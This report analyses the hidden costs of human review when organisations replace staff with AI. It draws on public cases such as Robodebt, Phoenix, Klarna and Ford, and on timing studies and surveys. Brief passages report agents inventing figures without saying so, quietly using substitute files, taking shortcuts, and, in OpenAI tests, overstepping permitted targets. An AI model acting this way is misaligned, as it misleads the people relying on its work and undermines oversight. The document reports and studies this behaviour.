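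The government raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people, without legal authority. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a transcript from the day the inquiry reported, the prime minister read out its accounts:

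| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Cost of setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971.4 |
| Savings | 406.2 |
| Net cost | 565.2 |

The inquiry said that the wider costs to society were real but did not try to measure them.

Its accounts also came too early to include the last settlement. In the first settlement, in 2020, the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. After an appeal, it agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts the total cost of the second settlement at up to A$548.5 million, including administration and legal costs. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Adding the full amount to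 the inquiry's figure brings the net cost to about A$1.1 billion. This total excludes the A$751 million because the government had no right to collect that money, and adding it could count the same loss twice.

This business case would have failed even if it had budgeted accurately for human review, because its main fault was legal. Calculating a debt by averaging was unlawful whether a computer or a member of staff did it. Proper review would have replaced averaging with evidence, but it would also have removed most of the speed that the forecast relied on. The inquiry recommended that departments record the basis for the assumptions behind such savings and give the documents to the finance department so that it could test those assumptions.

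### Companies that cut staff for AI

No auditor general has examined a company's decision to replace staff with AI. The evidence for the best-known cases is mostly statements by executives. *Invoice Enclosed* (2026), a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, collects these statements to argue that companies cannot simply cut staff and expect the same output. The post picks cases that suit its argument, but the companies themselves admitted most of the problems it describes.

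Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its customer-service chatbot was doing the work of 700 human agents. Klarna expected the service to be cheaper, with far fewer people answering customers. In May 2025 it started hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality.

Klarna kept the chatbot, however. In November 2025 it told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. These company figures are compatible with its return to hiring, because a company can rehire some people and still employ far fewer than before. If an assistant does the work of 700 people and the company hires back 200, the company keeps about 70 per cent of the labour saving, before subtracting the cost of the software. The larger uncertainty is how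 many customers left because of poor service, since those losses do not appear in the customer-service budget.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a smaller cut and reversed it completely. It introduced a voice bot to answer calls and declared 45 call-centre jobs redundant, assuming staff would have fewer calls to take. But calls increased, and team leaders had to answer phones. After the union took the bank to a tribunal, the bank restored the jobs, called its decision an error and apologised.

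The cut would probably have saved a modest amount, at most A$4.5 million a year even at A$100,000 a job, before subtracting the cost of extra hours, the dispute and the damage to the bank's reputation. It is also unclear how much of the rise in calls the bot caused. Customers may have rung back because the bot failed to help them, which would be an oversight cost, or calls may have risen for an unrelated reason, such as a change in interest rates. The bank could tell the difference by counting how many callers had spoken to the bot about the same problem in the previous few days.

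Ford's case, which CERIAS described in July 2026, mainly concerns the cost of errors. Its automated design and quality systems missed flaws that experienced people would have caught. Ford kept the systems but brought in about 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees. It then came first among mainstream brands in the research firm J.D. Power's initial quality ranking, for the first time in 16 years. Its chief executive spoke of potential savings of hundreds of millions of dollars from lower warranty and recall costs.

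If each engineer cost $200,000 a year, all 350 would cost $70 million, so the additional checking could easily have paid for itself. A business case that covered only the engineering budget would have missed this, because recall costs fall in a different budget. Ford is not a clear example of AI replacing staff, though. CERIAS says the veterans had left before their knowledge could inform the new systems, but it does not say that Ford dismissed them because of those systems.

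IBM reported a different cost. Its automated human-resources system handled about 94 per cent of routine requests and left the rest, including ethical dilemmas, to people. The automation may well have been worthwhile, because the remaining 6 per cent would have to take nearly 17 times as long as an average request did before to cancel out the time saved. But IBM now plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Its chief human resources officer said that without new recruits the company would have no pipeline of experienced staff in three to five years. This resembles the decline in reviewers' skill that Catalini and colleagues predict, and it would not appear in a business case that covered only the first two years. However, IBM's hiring plan covers much more than human resources, so not all of its cost can be attributed to the human-resources system.

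### Separating missing oversight from other causes

A useful test is to ask what would still have gone wrong if the organisation had kept enough people to check the work and handle difficult cases.

| Case | Work that still needed people | Other causes | Who established what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Correcting pay and processing unusual cases | Missing software functions, poor testing | The Auditor General |
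| Robodebt | Checking income before claiming a debt | An unlawful way of calculating debts | A royal commission |
| Klarna | Customer service of good quality | Too much weight on cost | Klarna's chief executive |
| Commonwealth Bank | Answering calls | More calls than expected | The bank, after a union challenge |
| Ford | Spotting design flaws | Weak information in the automated systems | Ford's executives |

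More advisers would have processed Phoenix's errors faster, but they would not have prevented the errors caused by missing or faulty functions. IBM, the contractor, told the department in 2012 that the system would cost C$274 million to build and put in place, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the ability to process backdated pay, rather than ask for more money. The auditors later checked 111 functions that were due at launch and found 30 of them missing. A fifth of the rest had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

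The staffing mistake nevertheless did damage before Phoenix replaced the old software. The queue at Miramichi grew from about 41,800 requests in January 2015 to 95,600 a year later. Part of that growth came from departments transferring their files to the centre, but the centre already had too few advisers. It had 92,000 files and could handle about 69,000. When the faulty Phoenix software arrived, the centre was about 150 advisers short. Because the staff shortage and the faulty software made each other worse, nobody can say exactly how much of the C$5 billion came from undercounting human work.

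The Commonwealth Bank is the simplest case in the table, because keeping the 45 employees would apparently have avoided the episode. It is also by far the cheapest of the failures with a known scale. The expensive failures had several causes, so their totals are not valid estimates of what forgotten oversight costs.

A project can lose money because of weak demand even if its oversight budget is correct. The US housing department's robot for training reminders had so little work to do that the project was already a bad one, and budgeting correctly for supervision would have made it look only slightly worse.

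### Savings that survived a check

Independent examiners have accepted some savings, though often only a fraction of what the sponsors had claimed. The royal commission into Robodebt accepted that the scheme had saved an estimated A$406.2 million, about a quarter of the A$1.7 billion in the budget. The comparison is rough because the budget package also contained other measures. The housing department's inspectors accepted about 7 per cent of the hours claimed as savings from its software robots.

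Robodebt cost more than twice what it saved, and the housing department did not know the full cost of its robots. Both cases show that an auditor can confirm a gross saving and still find that the business case was wrong. A company that reports only hours saved or jobs no longer needed is reporting the gross saving.

Confirming a net saving requires knowing what the old process cost, including its errors, and what the new one costs in every department it affects. None of the AI cases above includes this information. J.D. Power's ranking gives Ford's account some outside support because it does not depend on Ford's own estimate of its quality. However, the ranking measures the cars, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the returning engineers, the automated systems or something else.

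The larger collections of IT projects and offshoring cases are still the best evidence that many forecasts hold up, because more than half the cases in each collection met their forecasts. Few of those projects would have made the news, nor would an agent that processes invoices at a reasonable cost with two people checking its work.

### Why public cases cannot give a failure rate

Suppose 1,000 companies replace staff with agents and 100 lose money as a result. If the press reports half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, the public will hear about 50 failures and 45 successes. Someone who counted the stories would conclude that the strategy fails more often than not, when the true failure rate is one in ten.

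When a system is new, the bias is toward success instead, because companies announce savings at the launch, before complaints and staff shortages have built up. Someone collecting examples would have listed Klarna as a success in 2024 but probably as a failure in mid-2025. Surveys of employers who regret AI layoffs cover more companies, but they depend on what managers remember and are willing to admit.

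Which cases people know about also depends on how cases become public. Canada's auditors had access to the government's files, Australia's royal commission heard from 115 witnesses, and the Commonwealth Bank had a union that was prepared to go to a tribunal. If managers at a company with no union quietly moved six people from another department to correct an agent's mistakes, the case would probably never become public. The loss might be small, but such losses could be much more common than failures on the scale of Phoenix.

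A post-completion audit would reduce these biases. It compares a project's results with the approved forecast after the project has been running for some time. A company that audited every project, or a random sample, would learn about ordinary successes and small disappointments as well as disasters. Deloitte noted that some finance chiefs never compare the results of AI spending with the forecast.

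Phoenix shows how much a review's conclusions can depend on who carries it out. Two consultancies reviewed the project shortly before it went live. S.i. Systems, working for the department building Phoenix, interviewed only project staff, from a list approved by the project executives. It concluded that the system was ready, although its report listed serious concerns. Gartner, working for a different part of the government, warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments while keeping the old system running. Its report arrived 13 days before the launch, and the project executives went ahead without considering its findings.

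An audit also has to cover spending outside the sponsor's budget. In 2017 nobody in the Canadian government was adding up the full cost of fixing Phoenix, so the auditors had to survey other departments. Those departments had spent at least C$60 million of the C$145 million spent up to that March, or about 40 per cent, which an audit of only the department that owned the system would have missed.

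The way processing time is measured can also hide oversight. When the payroll department reports how quickly it processes transactions, it excludes the time staff spend verifying the work or waiting for documents from elsewhere. The auditors pointed out in 2026 that this makes processing look faster than it is. A company that timed its agents this way would leave out the checking done by staff, which is the work its business case was most likely to have underestimated.

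Goss Gilroy Inc.'s *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study based mainly on interviews and workshops, advised the Canadian government to revisit a business case regularly and not to expect savings until well after a system is in place. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* summarizes the study's lessons and accepts that the project reduced capacity too early and did too little to track benefits.

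The government is replacing Phoenix with a system called Dayforce. Its preliminary estimate of C$4.2 billion left out what departments would spend on the move, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found no plan to measure whether processing a transaction would become cheaper. The department has agreed to correct both omissions. To compare the two systems' processing costs, it will need to record what each transaction costs under Phoenix, including the time spent checking it, before the first departments switch in 2027–28.

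## How much time checking AI work takes

Canada's payroll department leaves checking out of its processing times, so its figures don't measure how long checking takes. Researchers have timed this work among programmers, consultants, doctors and other professionals. Programmers are among the easiest to study because their tools log every change and review.

### What review does to a hundredfold advantage

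When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of how well AI models do professional work, it said leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. The accompanying paper calculates how much of that advantage remains when an expert has to read the result.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of them, professionals compared AI models' work with a human expert's in blind tests. The average task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 at median wages. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, took about four and a half minutes and cost less than a dollar.

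Suppose the expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it and redoes the whole task if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review a draft, H is the time the expert would need alone and w is the chance that the draft is good enough. Review took 109 minutes on average. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human version 39 per cent of the time, and the paper uses that figure for w. The total is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model works 90 times faster than the expert, but the expert who uses it finishes only 1.12 times faster. The cost falls from $361 to about $307.

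The expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one passes. That takes (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes on average.

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Raw speed advantage | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

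GPT-4o had the largest advantage before review and rework were counted, but using it would have slowed the expert down. A business case that used GPT-5's raw price would forecast a saving of more than 99 per cent. Including review and rework cuts the saving to 15 per cent for a single try and 39 per cent for repeated tries. Either saving could justify a project with low set-up costs.

These savings may be underestimated, because an expert would not redo every draft that lost the comparison. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29 per cent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that share of the losing drafts, they would finish about 2.2 times faster. Patwardhan and colleagues also counted the time spent overseeing the model but not the time a supervisor would spend reviewing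 a human's work, which they assumed was always usable.

Other omissions favour the model. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, and it leaves out the cost of a disastrous one, although experts rated roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic. The tasks also came with full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their length, so a company would have to pay somebody to write the full instructions.

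The 109-minute review time is uncertain. The graders were comparing two or more pieces of work on a task they had not set, and a manager checking one draft of a familiar report might need much less time. The result depends heavily on this number. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that even if every draft passed, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each one would work at most about 3.6 times faster.

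Accounting has a similar gap between agent and human working times. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of audit tasks, agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for a human auditor. The comparison leaves out senior review and corrections. If review took 27 per cent of the human time, as in GDPval, a task that takes a human four hours would need 65 minutes of review.

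### Believing in a saving

Companies seldom time their staff with and without AI, relying instead on guesses from staff or managers. The best test of such guesses comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

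The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected to be 24 per cent faster, and after the study they still believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of nearly 40 per cent.

A manager who relied on the developers' estimate would budget 800 hours for a project that used to take 1,000. At the measured rate, it would take 1,190 hours, nearly 50% over budget. Asking developers who had already used the tools would not have helped, because using them barely changed their estimate.

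Screen recordings show part of the reason for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. On a job that took 119 minutes instead of 100, this checking and cleanup would take about 11 minutes. They also spent time writing prompts, waiting and doing nothing visible on screen.

METR's headline figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that ran from 2 to 39 per cent slower. Lijo reanalysed the data with a stricter method for small samples and got a range that just included zero. He also calculated that AI could have saved time on as few as 3 per cent of the tasks or as many as 82 per cent. Even if AI slowed developers down on average, a developer could correctly remember several tasks on which it helped a great deal.

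The finding of a slowdown is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less (range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off others. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

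People have since grown more optimistic. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That would cut task time by 67 per cent, well beyond the most favourable end of the second trial's range. The gap may partly reflect tasks missing from the trial and better models. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Companies that base a business case on staff estimates should at least check those estimates against a few dozen timed tasks.

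### Cheap work that is often wrong

The developers in METR's study did the work themselves with AI help. An agent that replaces staff does the whole task, so both the price difference and the possible cost of corrections are larger.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 runs by AI agents with 48 by freelancers with relevant experience, on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is 96 and 90 per cent less. On tasks that both freelancers and agents completed, the agents took 88 per cent less time.

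But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than the freelancers'. Some of the failures were hard to see. One agent could not read the figures on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Others could not open the files they had received, so they looked for substitutes on the web.

The study did not price the checking, which together with redoing failed tasks could remove most of the saving. If the $2.39 agent fails half its tasks and a freelancer redoes those from scratch, the rework adds an average of about $12.40 per task. If review takes 27 per cent of the time a freelancer would need to do the task, as in GDPval, it adds another $6.70. The total is then about $21.50, and the saving drops from 90 per cent to 13 per cent. If the agent failed only one task in ten, the total would be about $11.60 and the company would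 still save more than half.

The same study found that people who handed an entire task to an AI tool worked 17.7 per cent slower than people without AI, partly because they had to verify and debug the result. People who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3 per cent faster. The first figure is weak evidence because it rests on around three runs. Only about a quarter of the 48 human runs involved AI, and in a quarter of those the person handed over the whole task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these people may also have been less skilled to begin with.

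A time saving can also come from checking too little. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which business consultants worked on a problem chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. With AI and some training in how to use it, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in errors gives about 47 minutes saved for each additional wrong answer. If correcting a wrong answer later takes longer than that, the consultants would have done better without AI.

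### Review load in working organisations

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague would normally review before it takes effect.

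The company reached its goal in the tenth month, and by then AI was writing about 90 per cent of the changes. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
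| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Suppose people at the company used to comment on 390 of 1,000 pull requests a month, or 39 per cent. If the number of requests rises to 3,100 and the rate falls to 21 per cent, they comment on about 650. That is two-thirds more detailed reviewing than before, but keeping the old rate would have meant commenting on about 1,210. A business case that assumed the old rate would therefore have overestimated the company's spending on review. It would also have been wrong to assume that the existing reviewers could handle the extra work to the old standard.

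Whether the company saved money by reviewing less depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both findings are encouraging and fit the earlier calculation in which random checks cost more than they saved. But He and colleagues warn that counts of reversals and quick fixes can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had unusually favourable conditions for AI, including unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

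When people did review AI-written changes, they took about 20 per cent longer from first review to approval than for other changes by the same author, after He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change. But in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's in every month studied. Agents' pull requests were also more likely to be merged without any review, although the share merged this way was falling. Approval speed is therefore a poor measure of how much checking an agent needs.

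Reviewers report more work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational said AI had brought more and bigger pull requests, some from authors who took little responsibility for them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 26 per cent of reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. A company can discipline an employee who submits careless work, so this problem should be smaller inside a firm than in a public project.

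AI review tools have not clearly reduced the work of reviewing. At the multinational, developers who used them found it no easier to keep up. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's automatic reviewer, the people in charge reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests and 14 per cent more comments on each. Somebody has to read the AI reviewer's comments and decide which ones matter.

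Customer service uses a different measure, the share of cases that the agent passes to staff. Among the systems already described, it ranges from about 6 per cent for IBM's human-resources system to 75 per cent in the first year of Forrester's Salesforce study, with Derby's telephone assistant at 55 per cent. These figures come from the organisations themselves or their suppliers. The cost also depends on how long staff spend on each case. If the cases passed to staff take four times as long as the average case did before the agent was introduced, passing on 6 per cent of cases uses 24 per cent of the previous staff time, and passing on 25 per cent uses all of it.

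In medicine, AI can be worth having even when it adds time. Lijo summarises an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2025) in which doctors with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5 per cent higher on their reasoning. A hospital whose business case counted only minutes saved would reject the tool. The two minutes also exclude the time the hospital would have to spend monitoring the tool after installation. If an analyst spent two days a month comparing the tool's advice with patients' later diagnoses, the cost per case would be ten times as high in a clinic with 500 cases a month as in a hospital with 5,000.

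### Whether oversight is getting cheaper

Most of these timings involve models that companies have since replaced. An executive could reasonably object that the cost of oversight in 2025 is a poor guide to the cost of overseeing a system bought at the end of 2026.

Models have certainly improved. In GDPval's original tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated 47.6 per cent of its work as good as or better than the expert's. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives a score of 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI later reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5. If every win or tie counts as good enough, and the times for review and for the model stay as they were for GPT-5, the formula gives these results:

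| | Good enough | Model and review | Redoing failures | Total | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 114 min | 212 min | 325 min | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 114 min | 61 min | 175 min | 2.3× |
| A model that never failed | 100% | 114 min | 0 min | 114 min | 3.6× |

Time spent redoing failures falls by 71 per cent between the first two models, while total time falls by 46 per cent. Review therefore grows from a third of the total to more than 60 per cent, although it takes no longer. McKinsey's high oversight share for a bank agent could partly have the same cause, since human work makes up more of the total cost as other costs fall. A company comparing the agent with its staff should use the 175 minutes rather than the share.

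The newest models have improved on other measures too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The time per task fell from about 75 minutes to about 40. Astra still fell more than 27 percentage points short of full marks, so a company using it for similar work would still need people to find its mistakes and finish the work.

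Two other results are more directly relevant to supervision. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found that the hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for Astra. The rate measures how often a model that does not know the answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting it. An agent that admits ignorance takes less time to check, because staff can go straight to the doubtful cases. OpenAI also tested whether its models overstepped their permitted target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards used in its commercial version, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test was OpenAI's own and covered only one kind of misbehaviour.

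Better models can cost more to run. At its highest setting, Astra costs $3.26 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, about 60 per cent more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference of about $1.20 equals less than two minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour, so Astra is cheaper overall if it saves two minutes of checking per task.

For some tasks, review may already be unnecessary. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, write 140 briefs with figures from companies' financial filings, and it made no mistakes. On 20 of these tasks, adding a second AI model to check its drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the briefs alone, and the checker found nothing to correct. A business case that budgeted for full review of this work would overestimate the cost of oversight.

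### Fewer errors, longer tasks, less careful reviewers

Checking time does not fall in proportion to errors. In Lijo's model, a reviewer searches a draft until further searching is no longer worth the time. The best amount of checking is

κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the average time to find an error, R is the time to repair one and c is the time lost if one gets through. When q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 lost if it gets through, which makes q† about 0.85 per cent.

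If 10 per cent of drafts have an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft. Halving the error rate saves about three and a half minutes per draft, whether it falls from 10 per cent to 5 or from 40 to 20. At 1 per cent, the reviewer should spend less than a minute. A business case that assumed checking time would halve whenever errors halved would therefore underestimate checking time at high error rates and overestimate it near the threshold below which checking isn't worthwhile. The formula describes an ideal reviewer, and Lijo shows that it changes if errors are harder to find than he assumes.

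Companies also tend to give better agents longer jobs. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step, a ten-step job contains a mistake almost 10 per cent of the time. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per step but does 20-step jobs makes a mistake on just as many of them. If the longer job also doubles the time needed to find a mistake, the checking time under Lijo's formula rises from 12 minutes to 18. But the job has twice as many steps, so checking time per step still falls by about a quarter. GDPval supports the premise that longer jobs are harder, since models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours and progressively worse on longer ones.

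A higher volume of work can cancel out the time saved on each check. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled, so halving the checking time for each one would still have raised total checking time by about 50 per cent at a constant review rate. This is a problem only if the extra output is worth less than it costs to check. He and colleagues could count the additional code but could not measure its value.

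The most worrying reason checking costs might fall is that reviewers stop finding errors. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people assessed work that an agent had completed, such as sorting job applicants by location. Some of the work contained mistakes, and one agent had accepted a fictional place as being in Europe. When people looked only at the final output, one of ten assessments was correct. When people also compared the output with other sources or reran part of the work, 17 of 23 were correct. The numbers are small, and the more careful people may have been better reviewers anyway. Still, a business case that budgets for a quick look at the output should not assume that reviewers will catch as many errors as they would in a thorough check.

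Passi and Singh saw the same difficulty at a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. Some results looked complete until a closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data, so scientists had to examine the agent's logs as well as its answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers saved time by assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

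Better displays improve the speed of checking more than its accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A company that timed its reviewers would record a time saving, which would be real as long as the extra confidence didn't lead anyone to check less.

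Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, by planting errors in 30 per cent of drafts. No errors got through when he told the reviewer the true rate, but when he told it that the rate was 3 per cent, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the figures in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. The experiment shows what happens when a company bases its checking policy on a vendor's error rate that turns out to be wrong. It provides little evidence about bored employees, whose incentives Bastani and Cachon's contracting model describes, because the reviewer was following the arithmetic in its instructions.

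### Which costs grow with volume

*ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software projects that use agents, calculates the expected cost of rework for each task as

chance of rejection × hours to correct × hourly cost of the reviewer

and adds up the results for all tasks. Rework therefore grows with volume just as review does, and so do escalations.

Maintenance, monitoring software, written procedures and staff training depend much less on volume. In the example of the twenty clerks, two technicians cost $240,000 a year, and review and errors cost another $2.97 per case. If the technicians could look after any number of cases, the cost would be:

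| Cases per year | Technicians, per case | Review and errors, per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $4.80 | $2.97 | $7.77 |
| 200,000 | $1.20 | $2.97 | $4.17 |
| 800,000 | $0.30 | $2.97 | $3.27 |

The clerks cost $8.50 per case, including their supervisors and errors. At 50,000 cases a year, the agent costs $8.37 per case, including 60 cents in running costs, so the company would save about $6,500 a year on a system that cost $600,000 to build. At 800,000 cases, the agent is clearly cheaper, and further growth hardly reduces its cost per case.

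Small teams run into this problem first. Eric Helmer of Rimini Street told TechTarget about a drinks distributor that considered using AI to cut customer sign-up from two weeks to less than half a day. The AI was projected to cost about as much as three years' pay for the team that did the work, and the company kept its staff.

Showing that an agent needs no review is another cost that barely depends on volume. Lijo calculates that a company must check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent. At 15 minutes each, the checks take 88 hours. That is a small expense for a company with 200,000 similar cases a year, but a company with 1,000 would have checked more than a third of its work. A new model version could behave differently, so the company would have to repeat the test before it could safely continue to skip review.

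## What executives and workers report

Timed studies cover small groups or single companies. Surveys reach thousands of people in ordinary jobs, but people are bad at judging how long their own work takes. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, worked more slowly with AI but believed they had worked faster. A survey could reveal an undercount directly by asking companies what they forecast for oversight and what they actually spent. The firms behind the best-known surveys have asked vaguer questions, such as how many hours people lose to corrections, how much value they get from AI, or whether a bill surprised them.

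### Time spent checking

The most detailed figures come from Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*. The Work AI Institute, a research group at the AI software company Glean, ran the survey with university researchers in December 2025 and January 2026. It covered 6,000 full-time employees in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mostly at a computer. On average, they said AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the report's name for the work of making AI usable:

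| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
| Reviewing its output | 2.2 |
| Finding and fixing problems | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

Reviewing and fixing took 3.9 hours, and a business case would normally count both as oversight. Giving the AI information is more like explaining the work to an offshore supplier, and a company may have budgeted for it under training or set-up.

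Subtracting 6.4 hours from 11 leaves 4.6, but the subtraction may not be valid. Some workers probably deducted checking time when they estimated the time saved, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Others may have undercounted the time they spend on the tools. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, says in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people do not realise how long they spend working on the tools. According to Newport, in *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken*, Hinds thinks workers do not count all the time they spend waiting for agents to finish.

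The survey's percentages also imply that workers spend about 4.7 hours a week learning to use AI and building agents. If workers had also left that time out of their estimate, counting it would eliminate the whole saving. But some of the learning should bring benefits later, so a business case could reasonably treat part of it as an investment.

Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, reports a similar burden. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 AI users for the company in November 2025, all full-time employees of organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. Of these, 85 per cent said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. Nearly 40 per cent of the time saved went on correcting, rewriting and verifying output (HCAMag's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds* gives roughly 37 per cent), so an employee who saved five hours would keep just over three.

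Botsitting takes 58 per cent of the time saved in Glean's survey, a much larger share than Workday found, but reviewing and fixing alone take 35 per cent, close to Workday's figure for similar activities. *In the U.K., playing catch-up on AI* (Rich, 2026) reports that another software company, Freshworks, surveyed more than 12,000 IT decision-makers. Those at medium-sized companies spent an average of 25 per cent of their AI-related time fixing poor output, according to IT Brief UK. In Glean's survey, reviewing and fixing took 23 per cent of the time people spent on AI.

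Employees seem to think that checking and correcting AI's output takes up about a third of the time it saves them, or slightly more. Glean and Workday both have a reason to publicise a large number. Glean argues for AI that draws on a company's own context, Workday blames "one-size-fits-all" tools, and both sell alternatives.

Employees also have to correct AI work that somebody else produced. Researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp coined the term "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but does little to advance the task. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees in 2025. Forty per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took nearly two hours to deal with. In Glean's survey, cleaning up bad AI-assisted work took 19 to 23 minutes per incident. At one incident a week, an employee would spend about 90 hours a year on cleanup by BetterUp's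 figure and about 16 by Glean's. People asked about workslop may have recalled the worst cases, while Glean's figure probably includes many small corrections.

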